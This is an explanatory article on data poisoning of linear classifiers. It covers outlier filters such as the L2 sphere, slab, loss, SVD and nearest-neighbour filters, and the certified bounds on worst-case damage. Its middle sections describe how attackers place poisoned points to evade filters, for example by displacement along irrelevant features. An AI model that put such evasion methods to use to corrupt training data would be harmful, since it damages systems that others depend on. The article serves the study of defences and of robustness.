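# Outlier Filters Against Data Poisoning in Linear Classifiers, and the Attacks Designed to Evade Them

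## What is data poisoning, and what can it do to a linear classifier?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. The attacker supplies some of the training examples, such as emails, product reviews or malware samples, and chooses them so that the trained system makes more mistakes. Many systems gather their training data from the public, so an attacker may only need to create a user account, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017). A common defence is an outlier filter, which the defender applies before training to discard points that lie too far from the rest of their class.

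Linear classifiers are convenient for studying both the attack and the filter because they are among the simplest models in machine learning, and researchers can often calculate what one bad training point does to them. Researchers still use them for this reason. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests two linear models and a random forest because they are transparent and take little computation to train.

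### The classifier and its training

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list x of numbers called features, such as how often each word occurs in an email. The classifier has one weight per feature, and these weights form the vector θ. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results to get θ·x, and outputs the sign of the sum, for example +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. Some versions also add a constant to the sum, which is the same as giving every input an extra feature that always equals 1.

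Training means choosing θ using examples whose correct label y (+1 or −1) is known. The margin of an example is yθ·x. It is positive when the classifier gets the example right, and larger when the example is further from the boundary on the correct side. A support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier in most of the work on filters, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yθ·x), to measure mistakes. An email with margin 2 has zero loss. One with margin 0.4 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, so its loss is 0.6. One with margin −3 has a loss of 4. The loss grows linearly and without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side.

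Minimising this loss alone would let the weights grow to fit every oddity of the training set. L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the length ‖θ‖ of the weight vector, with a strength λ that the defender picks. The SVM is then the θ that minimises

F(θ) = (λ/2)‖θ‖² + the average hinge loss over the training points.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, use this objective, averaging over the points that the filter keeps. They judge the resulting classifier by its test error, the share of new examples it labels wrongly. Training uses hinge loss in place of the error rate because hinge loss is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a minimum that is not the lowest.

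### The game between attacker and defender

Both of these papers describe poisoning as a game:

1. A clean training set of n points comes in from the world.
2. The attacker inspects it and adds εn points, with labels of the attacker's choosing. The number ε is the poisoned fraction.
3. The defender receives the mixture, with nothing to mark which points are which, applies a filter and trains on what is left.
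4. The trained classifier meets the test data. The attacker wants a high test error, the defender a low one.

For a spam filter trained on 4,137 emails, ε = 0.03 means 124 extra messages. Koh and colleagues stop at 3% because real attackers may control only a small part of the data, while Steinhardt and colleagues go as high as 30%. In both papers the attacker can add points but cannot alter existing ones. Companies regularly take in new reviews, feedback and insurance claims, but an attacker would have to break into the system to change stored records.

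The attacker in this game knows the clean training data and the whole training procedure, including the filter. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker knows the test set as well. A spammer is unlikely to know all of this, but the assumption follows a rule from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883 that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. Steinhardt and colleagues add that a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details anyway. Koh and colleagues include the test set because an attacker who wants particular predictions to go wrong has chosen those test points and therefore knows them. A filter that holds against this attacker should also hold against weaker ones, though one that fails might still stop an attacker who has to guess.

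The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes several kinds of poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An indiscriminate attack, which NIST calls an availability attack, degrades the model's overall performance on ordinary inputs. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies this kind of attack on linear models. A backdoor attack plants a pattern in the training data so that the model later misclassifies any input carrying that pattern. Label flipping, in which the attacker submits examples with the wrong label, is a technique that can serve more than one of these aims. Filters of the kind described above have mostly been used against indiscriminate attacks, and "poisoning" below means those unless the text says otherwise.

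### Why an undefended classifier is exposed

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights θ. The gradient of the hinge loss with respect to θ is −yx for a point whose margin is below 1, and zero for a point whose margin is above 1. Each point with a margin below 1 therefore pulls the weights in the direction yx, with a strength equal to its length ‖x‖. If an email's word counts are all multiplied by a thousand, it pulls a thousand times as hard. Clean data seldom contain such a point, but nothing in the training procedure excludes one.

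We can turn this into a limit with a short calculation. Suppose every poisoned point has length at most R. Let θ_c be the solution on the clean data and θ_p the solution after the attacker adds εn points. To keep the arithmetic simple, we divide both loss sums by n, the number of clean points.

The total gradient is zero at θ_p, so the gradients of the clean objective and the poisoned points cancel there. The poisoned points' gradient is a sum of εn vectors, each of length at most R, divided by n, so its length is at most εR. The clean objective's gradient at θ_p therefore also has length at most εR. (At a margin of exactly 1 the hinge loss has a kink, where any vector between 0 and −yx can serve as the gradient, but its length is still at most R.)

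The penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² makes the clean objective at least as curved as a bowl of steepness λ, a property called λ-strong convexity. In such a bowl the gradient at distance t from the bottom has length at least λt. The bottom is θ_c. Putting the two facts together gives λ‖θ_p − θ_c‖ ≤ εR, or

‖θ_p − θ_c‖ ≤ εR/λ.

Koh and colleagues average over all (1 + ε)n points. This increases the right-hand side by at most ε/√λ, which is a negligible 0.1 in the example that follows.

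With ε = 0.03 and λ = 0.09, the regularization strength that Koh and colleagues selected for their spam data, the attacker can move the weights by at most R/3. This limit is about 3.3 for R = 10 and about 333 for R = 1,000.

*Pegasos* (Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro, 2007), a paper on a fast training method for SVMs, proves that the SVM solution is never longer than 1/√λ, whatever the data. With λ = 0.09 that limit is about 3.3, so two solutions can be at most about 6.7 apart. The bound already reaches that distance at R = 20, so for larger R it is true but adds no information. It is also weak at R = 10, where it allows a shift of 3.3, as long as the clean weight vector θ_c can be. The bound is useful to the defender only when R is small compared with λ‖θ_c‖/ε.

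A second calculation gives a rough idea of what an attacker can do with R = 1,000. Let the attacker put all εn points at one spot, at distance R from the origin in the direction opposite to θ_c, with the label +1. Suppose the poisoned solution still has a component a > 0 along the clean direction. Each poisoned point then has margin −Ra and loss 1 + Ra. The all-zero weight vector has loss 1 on every point. The poisoned solution's total loss can be no higher than that vector's, so ε(1 + Ra) ≤ 1 + ε, and hence a ≤ 1/(εR). At ε = 0.03 and R = 10, this bound is 3.3, which is too loose to be informative. At R = 1,000 it is 0.03, so the poisoned solution can have almost no positive component along the clean direction.

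A single point is enough if it is far enough away, because with ε = 1/n the limit becomes a ≤ n/R, which shrinks towards zero as R grows. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly note that one poisoned point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily. However, other directions in the data may carry part of the same signal, so erasing one does not by itself determine the test error. The calculation also allows features to take any value, but word counts cannot be negative, so an attacker on text would need a different method.

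Raising λ lowers the bound εR/λ but gives limited protection, because the classifier's labels depend only on the direction of θ. Doubling all the weights, for example, changes no sign. When λ is so large that every clean margin lies below 1, the clean solution is the average of yx divided by λ. Raising λ further then shrinks the clean weights and the attacker's possible shift in the same proportion, so the direction is as exposed as before. Koh and colleagues report that stronger regularisation can even make the classifier more vulnerable, because it becomes less able to fit the small group of poisoned points. An outlier filter aims to reduce R, the remaining quantity in the bound.

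### The first attacks

NIST traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that learned signatures of computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. The attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate messages.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov built an attack that improves a poisoned point step by step. It copies an example from one class and flips the copy's label. It then finds the direction in which a small move of the point would most increase the hinge loss on a separate validation set, moves the point slightly that way, retrains the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops increasing. The researchers tested the attack on a linear SVM with 100 training images, using pairs of handwritten digits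 (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0). In the runs they show, one added image raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, well above the error from flipping the label alone. In the altered images, the foot of the 7 straightens until it resembles a 1.

The single added image had a striking effect, but it made up 1% of a set of 100, and the runs shown are only examples. When the researchers repeated the experiment over many random training sets and added more points, the average error rose steadily with the poisoned fraction, but results varied widely between runs. One detail directly relevant to filters is that the error surface for a linear SVM had no upper limit, so the search would have pushed the point outwards forever if the researchers had not manually confined it to a bounded region. They also noted that their attacker sets the label of the added point, whereas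 a spam filter may take its labels from its users, and a spammer cannot be sure that users will mark a message the way the attack requires.

In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) gave such attacks a general form, as an optimisation problem with the defender's own training problem nested inside it. Later work kept this formulation. The attacker chooses a target weight vector and looks for the smallest change to the data that makes the learner produce it. In one experiment on 1,600 wines, each described by 11 measurements, the attack made alcohol content look like the only predictor of quality. It needed a total change of 370 on the researchers' scale, against 515 for a simpler method. This attacker edits existing records, which the game above forbids. The paper also claimed that its SVM problem is convex, but Mei and Zhu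 later told Steinhardt and colleagues that this was incorrect.

### Four datasets

None of these early attacks had to get past a filter. The studies of 2017 and 2018 added one, and both ran their two-class experiments on the same four datasets, so nearly every figure about filters and linear classifiers is for one of those datasets. Koh and colleagues measured the base error, which is the test error of an SVM trained only on the clean data.

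| Dataset | Task | Training points | Features | Type of feature | Base error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | Pixel brightness, from 0 to 1 | 0.7% |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | Outputs of a neural network, any real number | 1.3% |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | about 5,100 | Word counts | 2.9% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative review | 25,000 | 89,527 | Word counts | 11.9% |

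The Dogfish features come from Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and the attacker may set them to any values. This is generous to the attacker, since a real one would have to produce a photograph from which the network computes those values. On the two text datasets, a poisoned point must consist of whole, non-negative word counts, but the words need not form a sentence. A person reading the poisoned "emails" might well find them odd, but Koh and colleagues assume that there are too many messages for anyone to read, so a statistical rule must detect them.

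## How does a norm-based filter limit a poisoned point?

The simplest statistical rule of this kind limits how far each training point can lie from its class centroid, the average of the points in that class. The filter is called norm-based because a norm measures a vector's length, in this case the vector from the centroid to the point. The damage bound εR/λ grows with R, the length of the longest poisoned point, so limiting this distance also limits the damage. A smaller limit helps more, but in data with many features the defender often cannot make it very small without discarding clean data.

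### The L2 filter and the slab filter

Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the centroids of the two classes, and μ_y for the centroid of the class with label y. The L2 filter, also known as the sphere defence, gives each point the score

‖x − μ_y‖,

which is its Euclidean distance from the centroid of its labelled class. A point stays in the training set if its score is at most a radius r_y. The feasible set is therefore a ball around each centroid.

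The slab filter, which Steinhardt and colleagues introduced, uses the score

|(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)|.

The product measures how far x is displaced from its centroid along the line joining the two centroids. Displacement at right angles to that line does not change it. The score is scaled by ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, the distance between the centroids, so dividing by that gives an ordinary distance. Points with a score of at most s_y lie between two parallel planes, one on each side of the centroid, which is why the filter is called a "slab". Koh and colleagues describe the filter as looking for outliers only in the direction that matters for separating the classes, whereas the L2 filter treats all directions equally.

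A defender uses both filters in the same way:

1. Compute the two centroids from the training set.
2. Score every point.
3. In each class, set the threshold so that a chosen percentage of the points scores above it.
4. Discard those points and train the SVM on the rest.

A defender using both filters keeps only the points that pass both. The centroids in step 1 are calculated from all the points, including any poisoned ones, so the attacker has some influence over the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues also analyse the best case, an oracle filter that uses the true centroids. No real defender knows these, but the examples below use them because they make the geometry easier to follow.

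The L2 filter bounds the length of a poisoned point. By the triangle inequality, a point that passes has ‖x‖ ≤ ‖μ_y‖ + r_y, and this sum can replace R in the damage bound. The filter also bounds the point's loss, because the margin is yθ·μ_y + yθ·(x − μ_y) and the second term is at least −r_y‖θ‖. For example, if a classifier has a weight vector of length 1 and gives the centroid a margin of 2, a radius of 5 keeps the margin of any point that passes at −3 or above and its hinge loss at 4 or below.

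The slab filter limits displacement along the line through the two class means to s_y/‖μ₊ − μ₋‖. It does not limit displacement at right angles to that line, so a point a million units away in such a direction has a score of zero. The slab filter can therefore supplement the L2 filter but not replace it, which is why Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter essential.

### The threshold and its price

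Koh and colleagues discard 5% of each class. Steinhardt and colleagues set their thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which discards 30% of it, or 7,500 of the 25,000 clean training points in the IMDB reviews. A percentile rule removes a fixed share of the points whether or not anyone has attacked.

A low quota has a different problem, because an attacker can add more points to a class than the filter removes. About 30% of the 4,137 Enron emails are spam, or roughly 1,240. Suppose an attacker adds 124 messages (ε = 0.03) and labels them all spam, so that they make up 9% of that class. If the defender computes the 95th percentile from the mixture, the filter discards only 68 spam messages, and at least 56 poisoned ones survive however far away they are. To prevent this, the defender has to set the quota above the attacker's share of each class or take the radius from data known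 to be clean. The attacks that Koh and colleagues tested do not exploit this gap, because they are designed to place every poisoned point inside the feasible set.

Clean points near the edge of a class may also be useful for training. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the filter removes no clean points that matter much to the classifier. This assumption is harder to defend at a removal rate of 30% than at 5%. An attacker might also place poisoned points so that the filter discards particularly good clean ones. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their attacks, and they acknowledge that this favours the defender.

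### An example with 900 features

An invented dataset illustrates the limits of both filters. It has two equally common classes and 900 independent features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1 within each class. The centroids differ in only one feature, where μ₊ is at +2 and μ₋ is at −2, so they are 4 apart.

A point's squared distance from its centroid is the sum of 900 squared deviations. Each squared deviation averages 1, so the sum averages 900 and the distance is about 30. The deviations largely even out, so the distance varies by only about 0.7 from point to point. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) gives the general rule that, with d features of this kind, typical points lie about √d from the mean.

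Almost all the clean data therefore lie in a thin shell, so a stricter L2 filter gains very little. A radius of about 31.2 discards 5% of the clean points, and a radius of about 30.4 discards 30%. The defender loses six times as much clean data to shorten the radius by less than 3%. Real data vary more in norm (a long email lies much further out than a short one), so a strict threshold can gain more there.

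Suppose the attacker adds a point with label +1, displaced by 30 from μ₊ toward μ₋. It lands at −28, far beyond the centroid of the opposite class. Clean positive points vary by about 1 around +2 in this feature, so the poisoned point is 30 standard deviations out. It still passes the L2 filter because a clean point is also 30 from μ₊, though that distance comes from 900 small deviations rather than one huge one.

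A slab filter set at two standard deviations keeps points labelled +1 only if they lie between 0 and 4 on this line, so it easily stops the point at −28. It discards about 4.6% of the clean data, roughly as much as the 5% L2 filter. Tightening it also helps, since raising the quota from 5% to 30% would roughly halve the permitted displacement, from 1.96 to 1.04.

The attacker can respond by moving the point 30 units along one of the other 899 features. Its slab score is then zero and its distance from the centroid is still 30, so it passes both filters. A group of such points can shift an average considerably if they all lie in the same direction. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* puts the shift at around ε√d, which is 0.9 here for ε = 0.03. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) also notes that removing the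 furthest points deals with distant outliers but not with a tight cluster at distance √d.

The effect on the classifier is easy to calculate for a strongly regularised SVM, because its weights are proportional to the average of yx. The clean points contribute 2 to this average along the line between the centroids and 0 in every other direction, and the test error without poisoning is 2.3%. The table gives the error when the attacker chooses the most harmful position the filters allow, with a radius of 30 and a slab of two standard deviations.

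| Poisoned fraction | L2 filter alone | L2 and slab filters |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 13.3% |

At ε = 0.10 with the L2 filter alone, poisoned points at −28 contribute −2.8, which outweighs the clean contribution of +2. The weights reverse, and nearly every label is wrong. The slab filter keeps each positive point at 0 or above on this line, so the attacker cannot subtract anything from the clean contribution. The attacker can still add about 3.0 along an irrelevant feature, which turns the weight vector by 56 degrees. At ε = 0.03, the attacker cannot reverse the weights with or without the slab filter, so adding it makes little difference. It becomes important at about ε = 0.07, where the L2 filter alone no longer prevents the reversal.

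These figures assume exact centroids, plenty of clean data and strong regularisation. Under weaker regularisation, many clean points would reach a margin above 1 and stop affecting the weights, which would change the errors. A poisoned point would still be tightly constrained in one direction and almost unconstrained in the other 899.

Some statistical methods account for this limitation by using a distance test only as a first step. The algorithm in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) begins with naive pruning, which discards any point that lies much more than √d from more than a small fraction of the others. Under the paper's assumptions, this step removes no clean points. It excludes only the extreme cases, and a finer method then deals with the rest.

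### A ball around the origin or around the centroid

Some systems cap the length of every input, ‖x‖ ≤ R, which confines inputs to a ball around the origin. Like the L2 filter, this cap supplies an R for the damage bound, but it ignores the label and permits the same inputs with +1 as with −1. A ball around the class centroid can be more selective. If it is small enough to exclude the origin, then in some directions from the origin it permits no point with that label.

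In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) proved how much this difference matters in online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and the learner adjusts its weights slightly after each. Their learner is logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses a smooth loss instead of the hinge loss. Each example (x, y) adds a positive multiple of yx to the weights. The attacker knows the whole stream of clean examples, can insert up to K points anywhere in it, and wants the final weights to reach a chosen target θ*. The defender computes the centroids from a separate clean dataset that the attacker cannot alter.

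If the filter accepts only points within distance R of the origin, the attacker always succeeds quickly. The attack inserts points labelled +1 in the direction from the current weights to the target weights. Each point closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If that fraction were 10%, 44 points would reduce the gap by 99%. A smaller R slows the attack, roughly in proportion to 1/R, but never stops it. The bound εR/λ offers no protection here because this learner has no regularisation penalty to limit the weights.

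With a ball around each centroid, whether the same attack works depends on the radius. If the radius is larger than the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid, one of the balls contains the origin and so contains short points in every direction, and the attack works. But a small enough radius can make a target unreachable. Suppose the learner starts with all weights at zero and the target θ* misclassifies both centroids. If the radius is no larger than the distance from either centroid to the target's decision boundary, no number of poisoned points will produce θ*.

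Every point that passes the filter has a margin of zero or less under the target, meaning yx·θ* ≤ 0. The learner's weights θ are a sum of positive multiples of such vectors yx, so θ·θ* ≤ 0 at every step. If θ equaled θ*, this product would be ‖θ*‖², which is positive, so the learner can't reach the target.

Feasible sets that meet neither condition can give almost any result. Wang and colleagues construct a case with one feature in which a single poisoned point reaches the target if the attacker can choose its size freely. If every poisoned point must have size 10, the attacker needs at least 8 points, and if every one must have size 20, at least 551. Oversized points are inefficient because the learner already classifies them with great confidence and adjusts very little for each one.

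Similarly, an attacker facing the slab filter succeeds quickly if one of the slabs contains the origin. If each slab lies entirely on its own class's side of the origin, every permitted yx has a positive component along μ₊ − μ₋. Training then gives weights that start at zero a positive component in that direction too, so no attack can reach a target whose component is negative.

In the 900-feature example, the centroids lie only 2 from the origin, so an L2 radius of 31 is far inside the range where the attacker succeeds. Preventing a full reversal of the weights would require a radius of 2 or less, which would discard practically every clean point. A slab of two standard deviations reaches just to the origin and rules out a full reversal. It does not rule out turning the weights by up to 90 degrees, so the test error can still be high.

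Wang and colleagues tested the theory on four datasets: breast cancer records with 9 features, two sets of small images with 784, and IMDB reviews compressed to 100. The attacker's target was the exact opposite of the clean weights. Of the three filters, the slab did best and the ball around the origin did worst. The slab could block the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. The measured boundaries did not always match the predicted ones. With a small radius, attacks that should have succeeded failed because the attacker could add only 80 to 200 points. They succeeded when a larger learning rate gave each point more influence.

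A second experiment gave the attacker less freedom and also took into account the harm from discarding clean data. The attacker supplied 10% of the stream at random positions, without knowing what would come next, and the researchers counted errors over the whole stream. Thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the examples usually gave the lowest error. Stricter filters slowed learning, and looser ones allowed faster poisoning. The slab filter again did best. The ball around the centroid beat the ball around the origin on three datasets but not on IMDB.

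Two constructed cases in the same paper help explain why the dataset matters. In the first, every clean example contains all the information needed, and an attacker with a 10% share can cause errors on at most 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example is informative about only one, so an attacker with the same share will almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. The filter in both cases was a ball of radius 1 around the origin. A smaller ball would have excluded every clean example and left only poisoned ones to learn from.

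### Filters based on loss, singular values and neighbours

Koh and colleagues tested the L2 and slab filters alongside three others, including the loss filter. To apply the loss filter, the defender trains a model on the whole training set, including the poisoned points, discards the points with the highest loss under that model, and trains again. For a linear classifier this resembles the slab filter, except that the relevant direction is learned in training. The loss filter is also one-sided, because the hinge loss is zero for any margin above 1, so a point far out on the correct side passes.

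The singular-value filter assumes that clean data lie close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. It uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the data's total squared length. The filter keeps the top k directions as the columns of a matrix B and scores each point by ‖x − BBᵀx‖, the length of the part that lies outside them. Koh and colleagues choose the smallest k that leaves at most 5% of the squared length unexplained. The filter suits features that vary together, such as neighbouring pixels. In the 900-feature example, the features don't vary together, so the filter would need to keep about 855 of the 900 directions, and the score would cover only the remaining 45 or so.

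The k-nearest-neighbour filter scores a point by its distance to the k-th closest point in the training set, with k = 5 in these tests. It also works poorly when there are many features. According to *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019), two ordinary points with standard deviation σ in each feature lie about √(2σ²d) apart, which is 42 in the example. A poisoned point displaced by 30 along an irrelevant feature is also about 42 from the ordinary points of its class, so it passes the filter even with no other poisoned points nearby. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) states more generally that in high dimensions an outlier can match clean points in both length and distance to its nearest neighbours.

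All three of these filters are sensitive to a few added points. Several copies of a point are each other's nearest neighbours, at distance zero. A cluster in a new direction can put that direction among the top k. If the cluster's points share a label, the loss filter's first round of training also tends to fit them better, which lowers their scores.

The L2 and slab filters depend on the two class centroids, which a small fraction of poisoned points can move only slightly if the clean classes are compact. Koh and colleagues use this distinction to design their attacks, though they say it is neither precise nor rigorous. The classes in the 900-feature example are far from compact. If an attacker with ε = 0.03 placed every poisoned point in the positive class, 30 units out in one direction, that class's centroid would move by 1.7 units. That shift is small compared with an L2 radius of 31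 but large for a slab that extends only 2 units to either side.

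## Can the worst possible attack on a filtered classifier be bounded?

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one, and there are too many possible attacks to test. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore looked for a certificate, an upper limit on the damage that holds for every attack of a given size. They obtained an approximate certificate for the oracle filter, whose centroids the attacker cannot move. The same calculation produces a concrete attack. If the loss from that attack is close to the limit, the defender knows roughly how bad the worst case is.

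Calculating the worst case exactly is usually impractical, because the attacker's best points depend on the model that the defender will train on them. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* proves that even a narrower problem, finding the fewest label flips that could change one prediction, is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case. The certificate avoids this difficulty by bounding a simpler quantity.

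### From test loss to minimax loss

The certificate gives an upper bound on the test loss, which is the average hinge loss on new, clean examples. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate cannot exceed the average loss. A test loss of 0.1, for example, means an error rate of at most 10%.

Write D_c for the n clean training points, D_p for the εn poisoned ones and F for the feasible set. The defender trains on the points that lie in F. In place of a penalty on the weights, Steinhardt and colleagues require ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ for some fixed ρ. Their argument has four steps:

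1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training points. This is an approximation.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned points that pass the filter, still dividing by n. Hinge loss is never negative, so the total cannot fall. This is a true inequality.
3. Suppose that the defender trains on all the clean points, including those the filter would discard, plus the poisoned points in F. This is an approximation.
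4. Take the worst case over all attacks. After step 3, the defender's model minimises exactly the total from step 2, so the worst case is

M = max over D_p in F of min over θ of (1/n) × [L(θ; D_c) + L(θ; D_p)],

where L adds up the hinge loss over a set of points. M is the minimax loss. The attacker picks feasible points to make the training loss high, and the defender then picks the weights that make it as low as possible.

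Step 1 could fail if the attacker pushed the model into overfitting, so that it did well on the clean training points and badly on new ones. A standard theorem limits this risk. If every input has length at most R, then with probability 1 − δ the two losses differ by at most

ρR(√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)))

for all permitted weights at once. For the 13,007 images of MNIST-1-7 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.028. If ρR were 10, the permitted difference would be 0.28, which is larger than the losses that the researchers went on to certify. The real difference may be much smaller, and they also measured the test loss directly. But the theorem alone does not turn the certificate into a strict guarantee unless ρ is small or n is very large.

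Step 3 could fail if the filter discards important clean points, which is a real risk at a removal rate of 30%. These points still count towards the clean loss but no longer influence training, so the model may do badly on them.

### Swapping the order of play

M is still difficult to compute because it requires searching over whole sets of poisoned points. In M, the attacker moves first and the defender responds. Steinhardt and colleagues reverse the order, so the defender chooses θ first and the attacker responds. The attacker does at least as well moving second, so the resulting loss is an upper bound on M.

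The reversal also makes the attacker's problem easy. When θ is fixed, poisoned points no longer interact through training, and the best attack is to put all εn of them at the single feasible point with the highest loss. The total loss is then

U(θ) = (clean loss of θ) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point in F),

where the clean loss is the average over the n clean points. M is at most U(θ) for every permitted θ, including a badly chosen one. The all-zero weight vector, for instance, has loss 1 on every point, which gives the bound 1 + ε. That bound is useless as a limit on the error rate, so the aim is to find a θ with a much lower U(θ).

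For the L2 filter alone, the worst feasible point has a closed form. For label y, it lies at distance r_y from the class centroid μ_y, in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and its loss is max(0, 1 − yθ·μ_y + r_y‖θ‖). The radius therefore acts like a penalty of about εr‖θ‖ on large weights. With a larger radius, the defender must choose between small weights, which fit the clean data less well, and large weights, which an attacker can exploit.

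### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

To minimise U(θ), Steinhardt and colleagues use an online learning algorithm, which adjusts a model a little after each new example. It starts with all weights at zero and repeats these steps εn times, once for each poisoned point:

1. Find the feasible point with the highest loss under the current weights.
2. Calculate U(θ) for these weights, and keep it if it is the lowest value so far.
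3. Add the point to the attack.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point, keeping ‖θ‖ ≤ ρ.

When the L2 and slab filters are used together, the first step minimises the margin yθ·x over points inside a ball and between two planes. This is a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. The algorithm solves one for each label and takes the point with the higher loss.

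When the algorithm ends, the lowest recorded value U* is an upper bound on M. The εn collected points form a candidate attack. Training on the clean data plus these points gives a training loss A, which is a lower bound on M because M is the highest training loss that any feasible attack can cause. Therefore A ≤ M ≤ U*, and a smaller difference between U* and A means a more precise estimate of M.

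The regret of the algorithm limits this difference. Let θ_t be the weights in round t and (x_t, y_t) the worst point for them. The loss function for that round is

f_t(θ) = (clean loss of θ) + ε × (loss of θ on x_t, y_t).

Regret after T rounds is the total loss of the weights that the algorithm used, minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min over θ of Σ f_t(θ).

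Set T = εn and divide by T. Each point was the worst one for its weights, so f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t), and the first term becomes an average of upper bounds. That average is at least U*. In the second term, the average of f_t(θ) is the clean loss plus 1/n times the total loss on the collected points. This is the defender's training loss on the poisoned data, and its minimum is A. Therefore

U* − A ≤ Regret(εn)/(εn).

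For a convex loss and a suitable step size, the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed difference. It often falls faster, roughly as log(T)/T. Swapping min and max therefore makes almost no difference when there are many poisoned points. The guarantee is weaker with few points because the algorithm runs for fewer rounds. On Dogfish, it runs for 540 rounds at ε = 0.3 but only 54 at ε = 0.03.

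### A one-dimensional example

Even when U* equals M, the certificate can greatly overstate the harm. Suppose half of the clean points lie at x = +1 with label +1 and half at x = −1 with label −1. The model has one weight θ, which may be as large as the defender likes. Any positive θ classifies all the clean points correctly, and any θ of at least 1 gives them zero loss. The filter accepts points within a distance r > 1 of their class centroid.

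For a positive θ, the most harmful point with label +1 is at 1 − r, as far to the wrong side as the filter permits. Its margin is −θ(r − 1) and its loss is 1 + θ(r − 1). The mirror image with label −1 is equally harmful. This gives

U(θ) = max(0, 1 − θ) + ε(1 + θ(r − 1)).

As θ rises from 0 to 1, the clean loss falls at rate 1 and the poisoned loss rises at rate ε(r − 1). If ε(r − 1) is below 1, the total loss therefore falls until θ reaches 1. Beyond 1, the clean loss stays at zero while the poisoned loss keeps rising. Negative weights raise both losses. The best θ is therefore 1, and the bound is εr.

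For ε = 0.03 and r = 3, the bound is 0.09, which allows an error rate of up to 9%, but no attack can cause any errors here. The poisoned points can pull θ down with a strength of at most ε(r − 1) = 0.06, while the clean points pull it up with strength 1 until θ reaches 1, so training always ends with θ at 1 or above. The entire 0.09 is loss on the poisoned points, which step 2 of the argument added to the total.

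The same calculation for other radii, still with ε = 0.03, shows how large the discrepancy can become.

| Radius r | Certified loss | Clean loss after the worst attack | Clean points misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0 | 0% |
| 35 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 100% |

The attack can make the model misclassify the clean data only when r exceeds 1 + 1/ε, which is about 34. At r = 35, the attacker can put every poisoned point at −34 with the label +1. Training then ends at θ = −1/34, which fits the poisoned points and misclassifies all the clean ones. The certificate is accurate here because the loss has moved from the poisoned points to the clean data. It is loose whenever the poisoned points are misclassified and the model stays the same.

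In the 900-feature example from the previous section, with ε = 0.03, exact centroids and unlimited clean data, an L2 filter of radius 30 gives a certified loss of about 0.64. A slab of two standard deviations lowers it to about 0.09, because the defender can choose weights that use only the one informative feature. Under those weights, the slab keeps the margin of every poisoned point at 0 or above, so each point's loss is at most 1. The poisoned points therefore add at most 0.03 to the best clean loss of about 0.06.

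This result depends on letting the weight vector reach a length of about 2. If strong regularisation keeps the weights near zero, every point has a loss close to 1, so the certificate is also close to 1. The low figure therefore does not apply to the strongly regularised SVM in the earlier table.

### What the oracle-filter experiments found

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the certificate for SVMs on MNIST-1-7, Dogfish, Enron and IMDB, using an oracle filter that combined the L2 and slab rules. For each poisoned fraction, they ran the algorithm, trained an SVM on the clean data plus the candidate attack, and measured the SVM's loss and error on test data.

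Two simpler attacks served as baselines for the candidate attack. The label-flip attack copies clean points, gives the copies the opposite label and keeps those that pass the filter. The gradient attack moves poisoned points step by step to raise the test loss, as in the work of Biggio and colleagues.

On both image datasets, the certified loss stayed below 0.1 even at ε = 0.3. The corresponding upper bounds on the error rate were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. No attack the researchers tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The base errors were about 1%, so the attacks did some harm, but little for such a large share of poisoned data.

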